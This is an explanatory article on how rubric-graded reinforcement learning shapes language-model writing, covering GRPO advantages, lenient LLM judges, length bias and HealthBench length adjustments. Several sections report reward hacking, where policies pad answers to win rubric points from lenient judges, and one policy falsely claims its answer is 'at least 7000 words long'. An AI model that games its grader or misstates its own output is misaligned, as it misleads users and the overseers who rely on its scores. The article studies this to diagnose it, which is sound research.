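# Stylistic habits that rubric-graded reinforcement learning leaves in AI writing

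## How a rubric score becomes a training signal

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no single right answer, such as giving medical advice or explaining a field of research. Each training question comes with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The model answers the question several times, a second language model scores each answer against the checklist, and the training software adjusts the first model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this a standard method for tasks whose answers no program can check.

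The rubric is a proxy for quality, so an answer can score well in ways that don't help the reader, such as running long, using needless headings, or adding too many cautions. A *stylistic artifact* is a recurring feature that training made common and that doesn't help the reader. People often attribute these habits to the grading, sometimes correctly, but a model's style has several other sources, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

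### From a prompt to a score

A language model first learns to predict text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from a very large collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining. Developers then usually train the model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning typically comes last. In this stage, where rubrics are used, the model writes its own answers and the software reinforces the better ones. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and a version of it saved during training is called a *checkpoint*.

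A *rubric* is a written list of weighted criteria for judging answers to a given prompt. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. In the most fine-grained rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Applying the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq each have a weight of 5. Explaining why doctors give only a partial correction at first has a weight of 4, showing the calculation step by step has 3, and remarking on what the patient's base deficit indicates has 2. Two more items cover using the patient's data accurately and the "pitfall" of leaving out the risk of overcorrection.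 A language model, not a physician, wrote this rubric from a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues generated rubrics this way for about 20,000 prompts in medicine and as many in science.

For each prompt, the policy (a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B) then wrote 16 answers. Sampling is partly random, so the answers differ. An *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers, decided which criteria each answer met. In these experiments the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The verdicts combine into a reward through a normalized weighted sum:

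$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat y$ is the answer, and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. The value of $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between a rubric of seven items and one of twenty.

Most criteria are *presence-based*, meaning that an answer meets them by including something. *Absence-based* criteria penalize something undesirable and need a small adjustment to the formula. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give an answer the item's weight when it avoids the fault. Gunjal and colleagues got the same effect by phrasing pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation".

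The weighted sum, or *additive aggregation*, is one way to compute the score. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10, which worked somewhat better in their tests. The sum is still the most common method, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). Both methods reduce the judge's opinion of the answer to one number, which is all the next step receives.

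### From a score to a changed model

The update rule in most of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A reward of 0.6 means little alone, since it may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. GRPO therefore compares each answer with the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. If the group has $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the *advantage* of answer $i$ is

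$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The software makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. Other terms in the full formula limit how far a single update can move the policy, and can penalize the policy for drifting from a reference copy.

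Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight and the policy writes four answers. Three of them meet five criteria. The fourth adds three sentences and meets seven, and one of the added sentences contains a false statement that no criterion penalizes. The rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.55. Each shorter answer lies 0.05 below the mean and the longer one lies 0.15 above it, so the standard deviation is

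$$\sqrt{\frac{3\times 0.05^2+0.15^2}{4}}\approx 0.087.$$

The advantages come to about −0.58 for each of the three shorter answers and +1.73 for the longer one. (This divides by the number of answers, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) writes the formula out. Software that divides by one fewer would get −0.5 and +1.5.)

The update reinforces every token of the longer answer, including the false sentence. The number 1.73 doesn't show which sentences met the two extra criteria.

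A single update of this sort changes little, but training repeats the process over thousands of prompts and strengthens behaviors that recur. That particular false statement may never come up again, but the policy can add three sentences to its response to any prompt. If extra sentences tend to satisfy another criterion or two, training strengthens the habit of adding them on almost every prompt. It should also strengthen a readiness to assert things that may be untrue, as long as no criterion counts against it.

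Dividing by the standard deviation makes a narrow lead count as much as a wide one. If the fourth answer had met six criteria instead of seven, the advantages would have been exactly the same, because the spread of the group's scores would have shrunk along with the lead. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias in the algorithm, because it gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers score almost alike. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that when all the answers score exactly alike, the advantages are zero and the policy gets no training signal from the group, however bad the answers were.

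Criteria that every sampled answer meets therefore don't affect the comparison, and the update depends on whatever still varies, which can be slight. Yang and colleagues give the example of a generic criterion, "well-organized", that recurs across many prompts. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary satisfies this criterion each time, regardless of what the answer contains.

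### Other graders, and why rubrics spread

A *grader* is whatever produces the score used in training, and GRPO works with any grader. Two kinds were already common when people began using rubrics.

One method is to train a *reward model*. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers collected human comparisons between answers to the same prompt and used them to train a model that gives any new answer a single score. This works for any subject on which people can say which of two answers they prefer. However, the model's criteria are hidden, and Gunjal and colleagues note that such models tend to overfit to superficial features like length and formatting, and to the biases of the people who compared the answers.

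A reward can also come from a program that checks the result. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rewarded mathematics answers for matching the known solution and code for passing test cases. Its researchers used no reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs. They had no program to check answers to general prompts, so they used reward models there, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, to limit the same exploitation.

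Checkable rewards had brought large gains in mathematics and coding but had little to offer for a medical consultation or an essay. Rubrics promised to extend the method to such tasks. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a mathematics check is a rubric with one criterion, so the rest of the training procedure can stay the same. They reported relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test built on medical conversations and physician-written rubrics, over training with an LLM judge that gave only a 1-to-10 rating. Rubrics helped small judges the most, which matters for cost. Yang and colleagues put the price of a stronger judge at 20 times that of the one they trained with, which made it too expensive to use on every answer at every step.

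Developers could also read and edit a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list this transparency and control among the main motives for the switch. Developers also hoped rubrics would be harder to exploit. Wolfe, in the online overview *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, lists known biases of LLM judges, such as favoring longer answers and their own writing, and expects detailed criteria to reduce the risk. *Chasing the Tail*, a paper at the ICLR machine learning conference, reports that rubric rewards substantially reduce the problem of high scores for poor answers. Later experiments found plenty of exploitation that rubrics did not prevent, though a rubric may well still be better than an unaided judge.

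### How a bad habit earns a good score

The score that training raises is called the *proxy reward* because it stands in for the quality people want. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward while the intended quality stays flat or falls. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true objective. Definitions differ on how poor that performance must be. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as having hacked its reward only if it ends up worse than before training. The looser definition, which requires only that quality stay flat or fall as the proxy reward rises, also covers a policy that improves for a while and then loses part of the gain while its score keeps rising. Yang and colleagues saw this pattern in their runs.

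Rubric training can give a habit undeserved reward in three ways, and the example with ten criteria can illustrate each.

A judge can give credit for a criterion that an answer only partly meets. If a criterion asks for a drug's dose and its daily maximum, and the judge accepts an answer that gives only the dose, the policy learns that half the content is enough. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often judges give undue credit by comparing them with a panel of three stronger models. About 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts in medicine and 20% in science gave credit that the panel's majority refused. For GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, the figure was around 5% in both fields. The most common error during training was accepting an answer that supplied only one of two required elements, as in the dose example. Judges can also be biased. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based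 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and its experiments add known biases to the judge to track how the policy discovers them during training.

**The rubric omits a penalty.** Even a flawless judge would still give the answer with the false sentence 0.7, because no criterion mentions false statements. Mahmoud and colleagues isolate such gaps by contrasting the verdicts of strong judges that have the rubric with those of strong judges that compare whole answers without one (*rubric-free judging*).

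**Adding up the points lets easy items make up for a missing important one.** In the bicarbonate rubric, an answer that never recommends a dose loses 5 points, but it can recover them by showing its calculation (3) and remarking on the base deficit (2). The patient's doctor still has no dose, even though the rubric asks for one and every verdict is correct. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests whether summing causes this problem in clinical training by changing how the criteria are combined but not how they are worded.

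A better judge would fix the problem with the half-met criterion, but not the false sentence or the missing dose.

### What would tie a habit to a grader

A habit may have nothing to do with any grader. The best-known cautionary example is the word "wait". DeepSeek's researchers noticed that a model they were training by reinforcement learning suddenly began to write it much more often while reconsidering its steps, and they presented this as an "aha moment" caused by training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* then tested the base model, before any reinforcement learning, on 500 mathematics questions and found that it already used "Aha", "wait" and similar phrases. Training had made these phrases more frequent, but they came from the pretraining text.

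Stylistic habits also come from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied a Mandarin phrase equivalent to "not X, but Y", which Chinese commentators regard as a mark of machine writing. In all five families of open models they examined, the phrase was more frequent after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model, before any grader had scored an answer. A reward model also learns the tastes of the people who compare answers. In two public sets of preference data, Peng and colleagues found the phrase more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.

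The training algorithm can also shape text. GRPO's original formula divides each answer's contribution by its length. A below-average answer of 400 tokens therefore receives a quarter of the penalty per token that a 100-token answer with the same score receives, which pushes the policy toward longer bad answers even if the grader doesn't reward length. For above-average answers, the division favors brevity. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, and wrong answers became substantially shorter. How much the length bias matters is in dispute. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as minor in GRPO, where the two effects roughly balance, and larger in a related algorithm, GSPO. Before attributing long answers to a judge, it is worth checking which formula the training used.

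A natural first step is to compare checkpoints from before and after rubric training. If a habit is rare after fine-tuning and common after rubric training, pretraining and example answers are unlikely causes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) is useful here because six of its 13 checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 come from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it on example answers. The base model itself is harder to measure, because it needs a few sample answers in its prompt before it will respond sensibly, and it may copy their layout. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) therefore runs the comparison twice, once with lists and bold type in the samples and once without. Checkpoints show when a habit appeared but not which change caused it, because a stage of training brings new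 prompts, a new algorithm and a new grader all at once.

A more direct test is to check whether the grader rewards the habit. Peng and colleagues took answers containing the Mandarin phrase and either reordered it or cut the rejected half, leaving the rest of the text alone. Most of the reward models and both LLM judges they tested tended to favor the original wording. Small edits like these give good evidence of an incentive if the grader tested is the one used in training, or close to it. Outsiders seldom know which grader was used to train a commercial model.

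The strongest evidence that a grader causes a habit comes from changing the grader and training again. Mahmoud and colleagues come close to this for judge quality, because their main runs within each field differ only in the judge. To test the cause of a single habit, an experimenter would change only the criterion or bias that seems to reward it, keep the starting model, prompts and training budget fixed, repeat the run with several random seeds, and check whether the habit's frequency changes. Peng and colleagues say that their checkpoint and preference data are observational and that only controlled retraining could establish the cause.

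Finding out whether the habit does harm takes a separate test with a *reference judge*, a stronger judge that isn't used in training. Yang and colleagues scored the same answers with their training judge and a reference judge every 20 steps. Both scores rose at first, but then the reference score fell while the training score kept rising. A constant bias in the reference judge could not explain the fall, because it would make the scores too high or too low throughout. Yang and colleagues concede that a reference judge whose errors shift as the policy changes could produce the same pattern. The fall also doesn't show which of the policy's new habits caused it.

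## Long answers and length targets

Well before anyone used rubrics, researchers noticed that models trained on human preferences wrote longer answers than the models they started from. In early papers, they largely dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the apparent improvement was simply length.

### How much of the gain was length

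"A Long Way to Go" studied 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained on three sets of preference data. In WebGPT, people had compared answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes on a technical forum decided which answer was better. In RLCD, a language model had written a helpful and a deliberately unhelpful reply to the same conversation. A reward model learned to predict the preferences in each set, and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a forerunner of GRPO) trained the policy to raise the reward model's score. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

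Singhal and colleagues then sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bin. If the policy had learned to write better answers of a given length, rewards would have risen within the bins. Increases within bins made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from answers getting longer. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. In a run that kept the policy closer to its starting point, the share was 15%.

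They also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length. The reward was $1-|\ell/L-1|$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $L$ is the target length, so it was highest when the answer hit the target. LLM judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack.

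The judges' preference for long text can't fully explain this result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model gave even longer text, but it won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model matters here, because it discourages padding by repetition, so the model lengthens its answers with fuller description instead.

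They traced most of the growth in length to the reward models, whose scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. When they balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model then picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Another intervention lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 with no loss of accuracy.

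Length mattered less in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), which compared reward models with programs that check answers. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the base model averaged 668 tokens, and policies trained with a checking program averaged about 440. With a reward model, the average ranged from 400 tokens after training on mathematics prompts to 729 after training on chat prompts, so training with a reward model doesn't always lengthen answers. On another benchmark, a statistical correction for length and formatting lowered the win rates of the policies trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points and didn't change their ranking. These policies had clearly gained something other than length, although a win rate is a different measure from a share of reward.

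### Correcting a score for length

Most such corrections descend from the one introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the score is how often the model wins. This score was easy to change with a prompt. The baseline model won 64.3% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to answer in as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% when told to be concise.

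The correction has two steps. A regression first learns to predict the judge's choices from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction:

$$P(\text{win})=\operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta+\phi\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)+\psi\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Here $\theta$ is the model's quality relative to the baseline, $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $\phi$ is how strongly length influences the judge. The last term is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The second step recomputes the win rate with $\Delta$ set to zero.

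Suppose a model's answers match the baseline's length on half the instructions, and it wins 40% of those. On the other half its answers are 600 characters longer, and it wins 60%. Its raw win rate is 50%. Leaving difficulty aside, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The differences are 0 and 600 characters, with a standard deviation of 300, so $\Delta/s$ is 0 or 2 and its tanh is 0 or 0.964.
2. On the equal-length half, $\operatorname{logistic}(\theta)=0.40$, which gives $\theta\approx-0.405$.
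3. On the longer half, $\operatorname{logistic}(-0.405+0.964\,\phi)=0.60$, which gives $\phi\approx0.84$.
4. With $\Delta=0$ everywhere, the win rate is $\operatorname{logistic}(-0.405)=40\%$.

The model is behind the baseline on the half of the pairs where both answers are the same length, though it seemed level overall. Few pairs in real data match exactly in length, so this comparison has to be estimated from a fitted curve.

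After the correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions about detail. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for that improvement was modest (p = 0.07). Models with short answers moved up the ranking, and the largest falls were among open models trained on preferences, which fits the suspicion that some of them had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. Dubois and colleagues also had to guard against manipulation through short answers. A developer could truncate the answers a model was bad at, so that the correction would attribute its failures to length. Mild regularization of $\phi$ makes the regression attribute such failures to the model first.

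The correction can also take away credit that a model deserves, because if the model writes more on the instructions it handles best, the regression may attribute its skill to length. Longer answers also often contain more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes work from 2024 that splits a win rate into a part independent of length and a part due to the amount of information, and concludes that long answers win mainly because they contain more information. It also describes a finding that GPT-4 judges systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong. Both can be true, because an answer can be more informative and still contain a mistake that the judge misses.

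### Judges, checklists and the update rule

Under rubric training, answers can get longer because the judge is biased toward long text, because the rubric has more items than a short answer can meet, or because of how GRPO distributes its updates.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether judges favor length or quality by pairing answers with longer versions that were no better and with truncated versions. A judge that goes only by length picks the longer text every time, while one that goes by quality should reject the truncated answer and show no preference for the padded one. Three judges, one of them a Llama model, favored the padded versions, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44. A Claude model slightly disfavored them, at −0.12. All four chose the complete answer over the truncated one in at least 88% of cases, so even the biased judges could tell when an answer was complete.

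People often like longer answers too, so *PRIMEAPE* (2026) used human choices as a fairer baseline. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in Gunjal and colleagues' training runs, favored longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favored them slightly less than people did. When people called a tie but a judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) still found a length bias in all five of the 2026 LLM judges it tested, although their tendency to favor an answer for its position had almost disappeared. For scientific answers with citations, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found strong length preferences in some judges but no significant one in people.

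All of these tests compare whole answers. A judge that checks one criterion at a time has less discretion, and it is unclear how much of the bias carries over.

A long enough rubric will reward longer answers even if the judge has no preference for length. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria and meeting each takes about 100 characters. A 1,000-character answer can earn at most half the points, however well its content is chosen. Spending another 100 characters on an unmet criterion adds 5% of the points, and the rubric has no penalty for the extra reading. Mahmoud and colleagues studied answers that nearly tripled in length during training and found that longer ones met more presence-based criteria, while success on absence-based criteria had essentially no relation to length. A better judge wouldn't remove this incentive, but a careful one should give no points for padding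 that meets no criterion. An experimenter can therefore test separately for the judge's preference for length and the rubric's incentive by adding empty text to some answers and relevant but unneeded text to others.

GRPO contributes to long answers by dividing each answer's loss by its length, which weakens the penalty per token on long bad answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* divides by a constant instead and calls the corrected version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". Its main comparison trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both versions while the reward was rising, but only under the original formula did they keep growing after the reward leveled off. The paper also found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published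 formula doesn't contain it. The division probably came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every stretch of text has the same length.

Long answers tend to score above the group's average under a rubric because they cover more criteria. Among above-average answers, GRPO's division by answer length favors shorter ones, so it should slow the growth in length. GRPO's formula is therefore a better explanation for long answers that score badly than for long answers that score well.

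The choice of reward can affect response length more than the choice of algorithm. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a policy trained with ordinary GRPO on final results alone wrote shorter and shorter responses until they were nearly empty. With the study's rubric-based reward but no length penalty, responses grew without limit and became unstable. The full reward, which included the penalty, kept their length steady.

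### Penalties and targets in training

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), which trains models to write as human users do, penalizes messages whose length falls outside a tolerance band around the length of the real person's message. The penalty grows in proportion to how far the length falls outside the band, up to a cap, and is heavier for messages that are too short.

A rubric can also contain a word-count criterion. A program can check the count exactly, but an LLM judge may accept the length that a response claims to have. A policy trained in *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) produced a response that included the claim that it was "at least 7000 words long".

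Length penalties usually shorten text, and quality often falls too. Singhal and colleagues subtracted an amount from the reward that rose with length, scaled to the spread of the rewards. On WebGPT and Stack, training then failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, and judges preferred the new answers to those from ordinary training only 44% of the time. Rescaling the rewards worked better on WebGPT. It cut the average from 230 tokens to 128, and judges still preferred the new answers 49% of the time, so much of the length added by ordinary training there had evidently made no difference that the judges could detect.

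*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) penalized the length of the reasoning a model writes before its answer, not the answer itself. The penalty began at 8,000 tokens and rose until the reward reached zero beyond 16,000. With the penalty, the model scored 20.9 on CL-bench, the study's main test, compared with 24.6 after rubric training without it. The model had scored 22.8 before any reinforcement learning, so the penalty more than erased the gain. With the penalty, its reasoning averaged 4,012 tokens, about half the length at which the penalty started.

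Subtracting a penalty from the reward can also reverse the order of two answers. If a thorough answer scores 0.70 and a thinner one 0.65, a deduction of 0.10 for the thorough answer's length makes the thinner one the winner, and the policy learns to leave things out. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) proposes a rule against this. The software first computes each answer's advantage from quality alone and then adjusts it:

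$$\tilde A_i=A_i^{q}+\lambda_g h_i$$

Here $A_i^q$ is the quality advantage of answer $i$, $h_i$ is a brevity bonus between 0 and 1, and $\lambda_g$ sets how much brevity can count in that group of answers. Only shorter answers with a positive quality advantage get a bonus, so a poor answer gains nothing by being short and a good long answer keeps its positive advantage. The rule depends on the grader to identify good answers. If the grader gives too much credit for coverage, the bonus will go to shorter answers among those that cover the most, and shortening them won't necessarily make them better. In the clinical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, cutting answers by 42% left their appropriateness about the same.

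### Length-adjusted HealthBench scores

In 2026 length correction reached rubric-based evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria on HealthBench, and that developers could use this to raise scores without making answers more useful. OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, measured how the score changed with length, and now subtracts that effect. For an answer of $\ell$ characters with a raw score $s$ between 0 and 1, *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) writes the adjustment as

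$$s_{\text{len}}=s-c(\ell-2000)$$

HealthBench's length adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged, lowers the scores of longer answers and raises those of shorter ones. On a 100-point scale, the adjustment per 500 characters is 2.99 points on the original HealthBench, 3.92 on its Hard version and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' own conversations with a chatbot. It is only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, where scores are already around 95 and extra text can add little.

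GPT-5.1 scored 41.4 on HealthBench Hard with answers averaging 4,049 characters. That is 2,049 above the reference length, so the deduction is $2{,}049/500\times3.92\approx16.1$ points, leaving an adjusted score of about 25. GPT-5.4 had a raw score of 30.3, but its answers averaged 2,161 characters, so it lost little more than a point. The adjustment turns GPT-5.4's eleven-point deficit into a lead of about four points.

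OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the figures for successive models:

| Model | HealthBench, raw / adjusted | Mean characters | Professional, raw / adjusted | Mean characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 / 57.7 | 2,904 | 51.0 / 46.2 | 3,616 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 / 50.9 | 4,222 | 48.0 / 39.6 | 4,863 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 / 56.8 | 2,645 | 50.0 / 45.9 | 3,400 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 / 54.0 | 2,275 | 51.9 / 48.1 | 3,308 |
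| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 / 56.5 | 2,313 | 57.2 / 51.8 | 3,818 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 / 57.0 | 1,764 | 64.1 / 60.5 | 3,228 |

On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score but the lowest length-adjusted score. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the raw score fell by almost nine points and answers shrank by more than half, while the adjusted score rose. On the Professional version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored seven raw points higher than GPT-5.5 with shorter answers, so longer answers cannot explain the gain.

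Most of the shortening came before OpenAI began reporting adjusted scores with GPT-5.5, which suggests that the adjustment wasn't the main cause. OpenAI says the models' prompts contain no details of the penalty, and its short account of their training doesn't mention length. KMed-31B, a medical model whose developers set no explicit length limit in post-training, averages roughly 4,100 characters per answer on the Hard version and 4,400 on Professional. The contrast with OpenAI's models fits the idea that answers stay long unless developers work to shorten them, though the models differ in many other ways.

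The size of the deduction is also specific to the models that OpenAI measured. Models that gain more from each extra paragraph will still score higher by writing longer answers, and models that gain less will lose points unfairly. The reference length is a convention too. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated its own slope from ten models and used their median answer length, 1,151 characters for its standardized cases, as the zero point.

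None of these studies shows models' answers clustering at a length threshold. The HealthBench formula gives little reason to expect it, since 2,000 characters is only where the adjustment changes sign. Cutting 500 characters earns the same number of points whether the answer starts at 2,500 characters or 2,000. A policy trained on the adjusted score should keep adding text as long as the next 500 characters earn more points than the adjustment subtracts, and the length at which it stops will vary by question. Answers might well cluster at the edge of a tolerance band or at a hard cap, because the penalty for another sentence changes abruptly there.

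The published figures are averages, so they can't show whether answer lengths cluster around the threshold. Several OpenAI models average close to 2,000 characters on HealthBench but well over 3,000 on the Professional version, which has the same reference length. To detect clustering, a researcher would need the lengths of individual answers from policies trained with different thresholds, to see whether a peak moved with the threshold. The clearest example of a length target on this benchmark involves prompting rather than training. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a system for HealthBench Professional whose final component aims for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and has a hard cap of 4,000.

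## Answers that cover the checklist but get worse

Longer answers are not necessarily better. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained models on medical and scientific rubrics. Stronger judges then applied the same rubrics to check how much of the credit given in training was deserved, and also compared whole answers without a rubric. When the training judge was weak, a large and growing share of the new credit was undeserved. When it was strong, most of the new credit was deserved, but the judges without a rubric still preferred the answers from before training.

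### Two training judges and a panel

In the main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model already tuned to follow instructions, as the policy. They trained it once for each combination of field and judge, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. The prompts and rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), a collection in which language models write the weighted criteria for each prompt.

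The reference judges were a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from three different companies and so are less likely to all share the same quirk. On answers from the untrained policy, the strong training judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared all these judges with human experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field on answers written by GPT-4 models. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the criteria experts marked as met and those they marked as unmet, and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both, within the panel members' range. The panel is therefore a better reference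 than the weak judge, but this test gives no reason to trust it over the strong one.

### How much of the new credit was wrong

During training, the judge starts to mark criteria as met that it had marked as unmet before. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{all newly credited criteria}}$$

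Suppose the training judge credits an early answer with meeting four of ten criteria and a later answer to the same prompt with meeting eight. Of the four new credits, the panel unanimously rejects two, splits on one and accepts one. The exploitation rate is the share of new credits unanimously rejected, which here is 2/4, or 50%. Counting the split verdict as deserved keeps the estimate conservative.

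Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The high starting levels are not good evidence of exploitation, because a judge that makes random errors will give some new credits wrongly even if the policy learns nothing. The rise is better evidence, but part of it may have occurred because the policy was running out of real improvements, which would leave a larger share of errors among the new credits.

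The panel's scores support the view that the answers eventually got worse. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The policy's HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, also peaked early at 29.3 out of 100 and ended at 27.7. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9 and stayed close to that.

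Mahmoud and colleagues could do only one training run per setting, so chance may explain some of the differences between runs. But the rise under the weak medical judge seems robust, since it was about 25 points for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues saw the judges' scores diverge in a newer model family, Qwen3. GPT-4o-mini's score for their 8-billion-parameter medical policy rose to 72% on the Hard version of HealthBench, while the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240.

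Judges also make the opposite mistake and withhold credit that an answer deserves. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) argues that this matters less in training, because it can slow learning but doesn't reward failures. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable graders, concludes that rubric judges tend to be too generous, based partly on Mahmoud and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o-mini. In science, only 4.4% of the model's verdicts wrongly withheld credit, far fewer than wrongly gave it.

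### What the judges overlooked

To find out how the training judge went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrongly credited criteria and all the judges' explanations. For each criterion, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence about what the training judge had failed to enforce, leaving out the medical or scientific content. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into three kinds of error.

The most common is to accept part of a criterion that has several parts, such as a drug's dose without its daily maximum.

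Judges also give credit for things an answer only implies. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

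The remaining kind is loose matching, in which the judge accepts a related idea or anything on the right topic. One medical criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A loose judge would accept a statement that blood volume rises during pregnancy.

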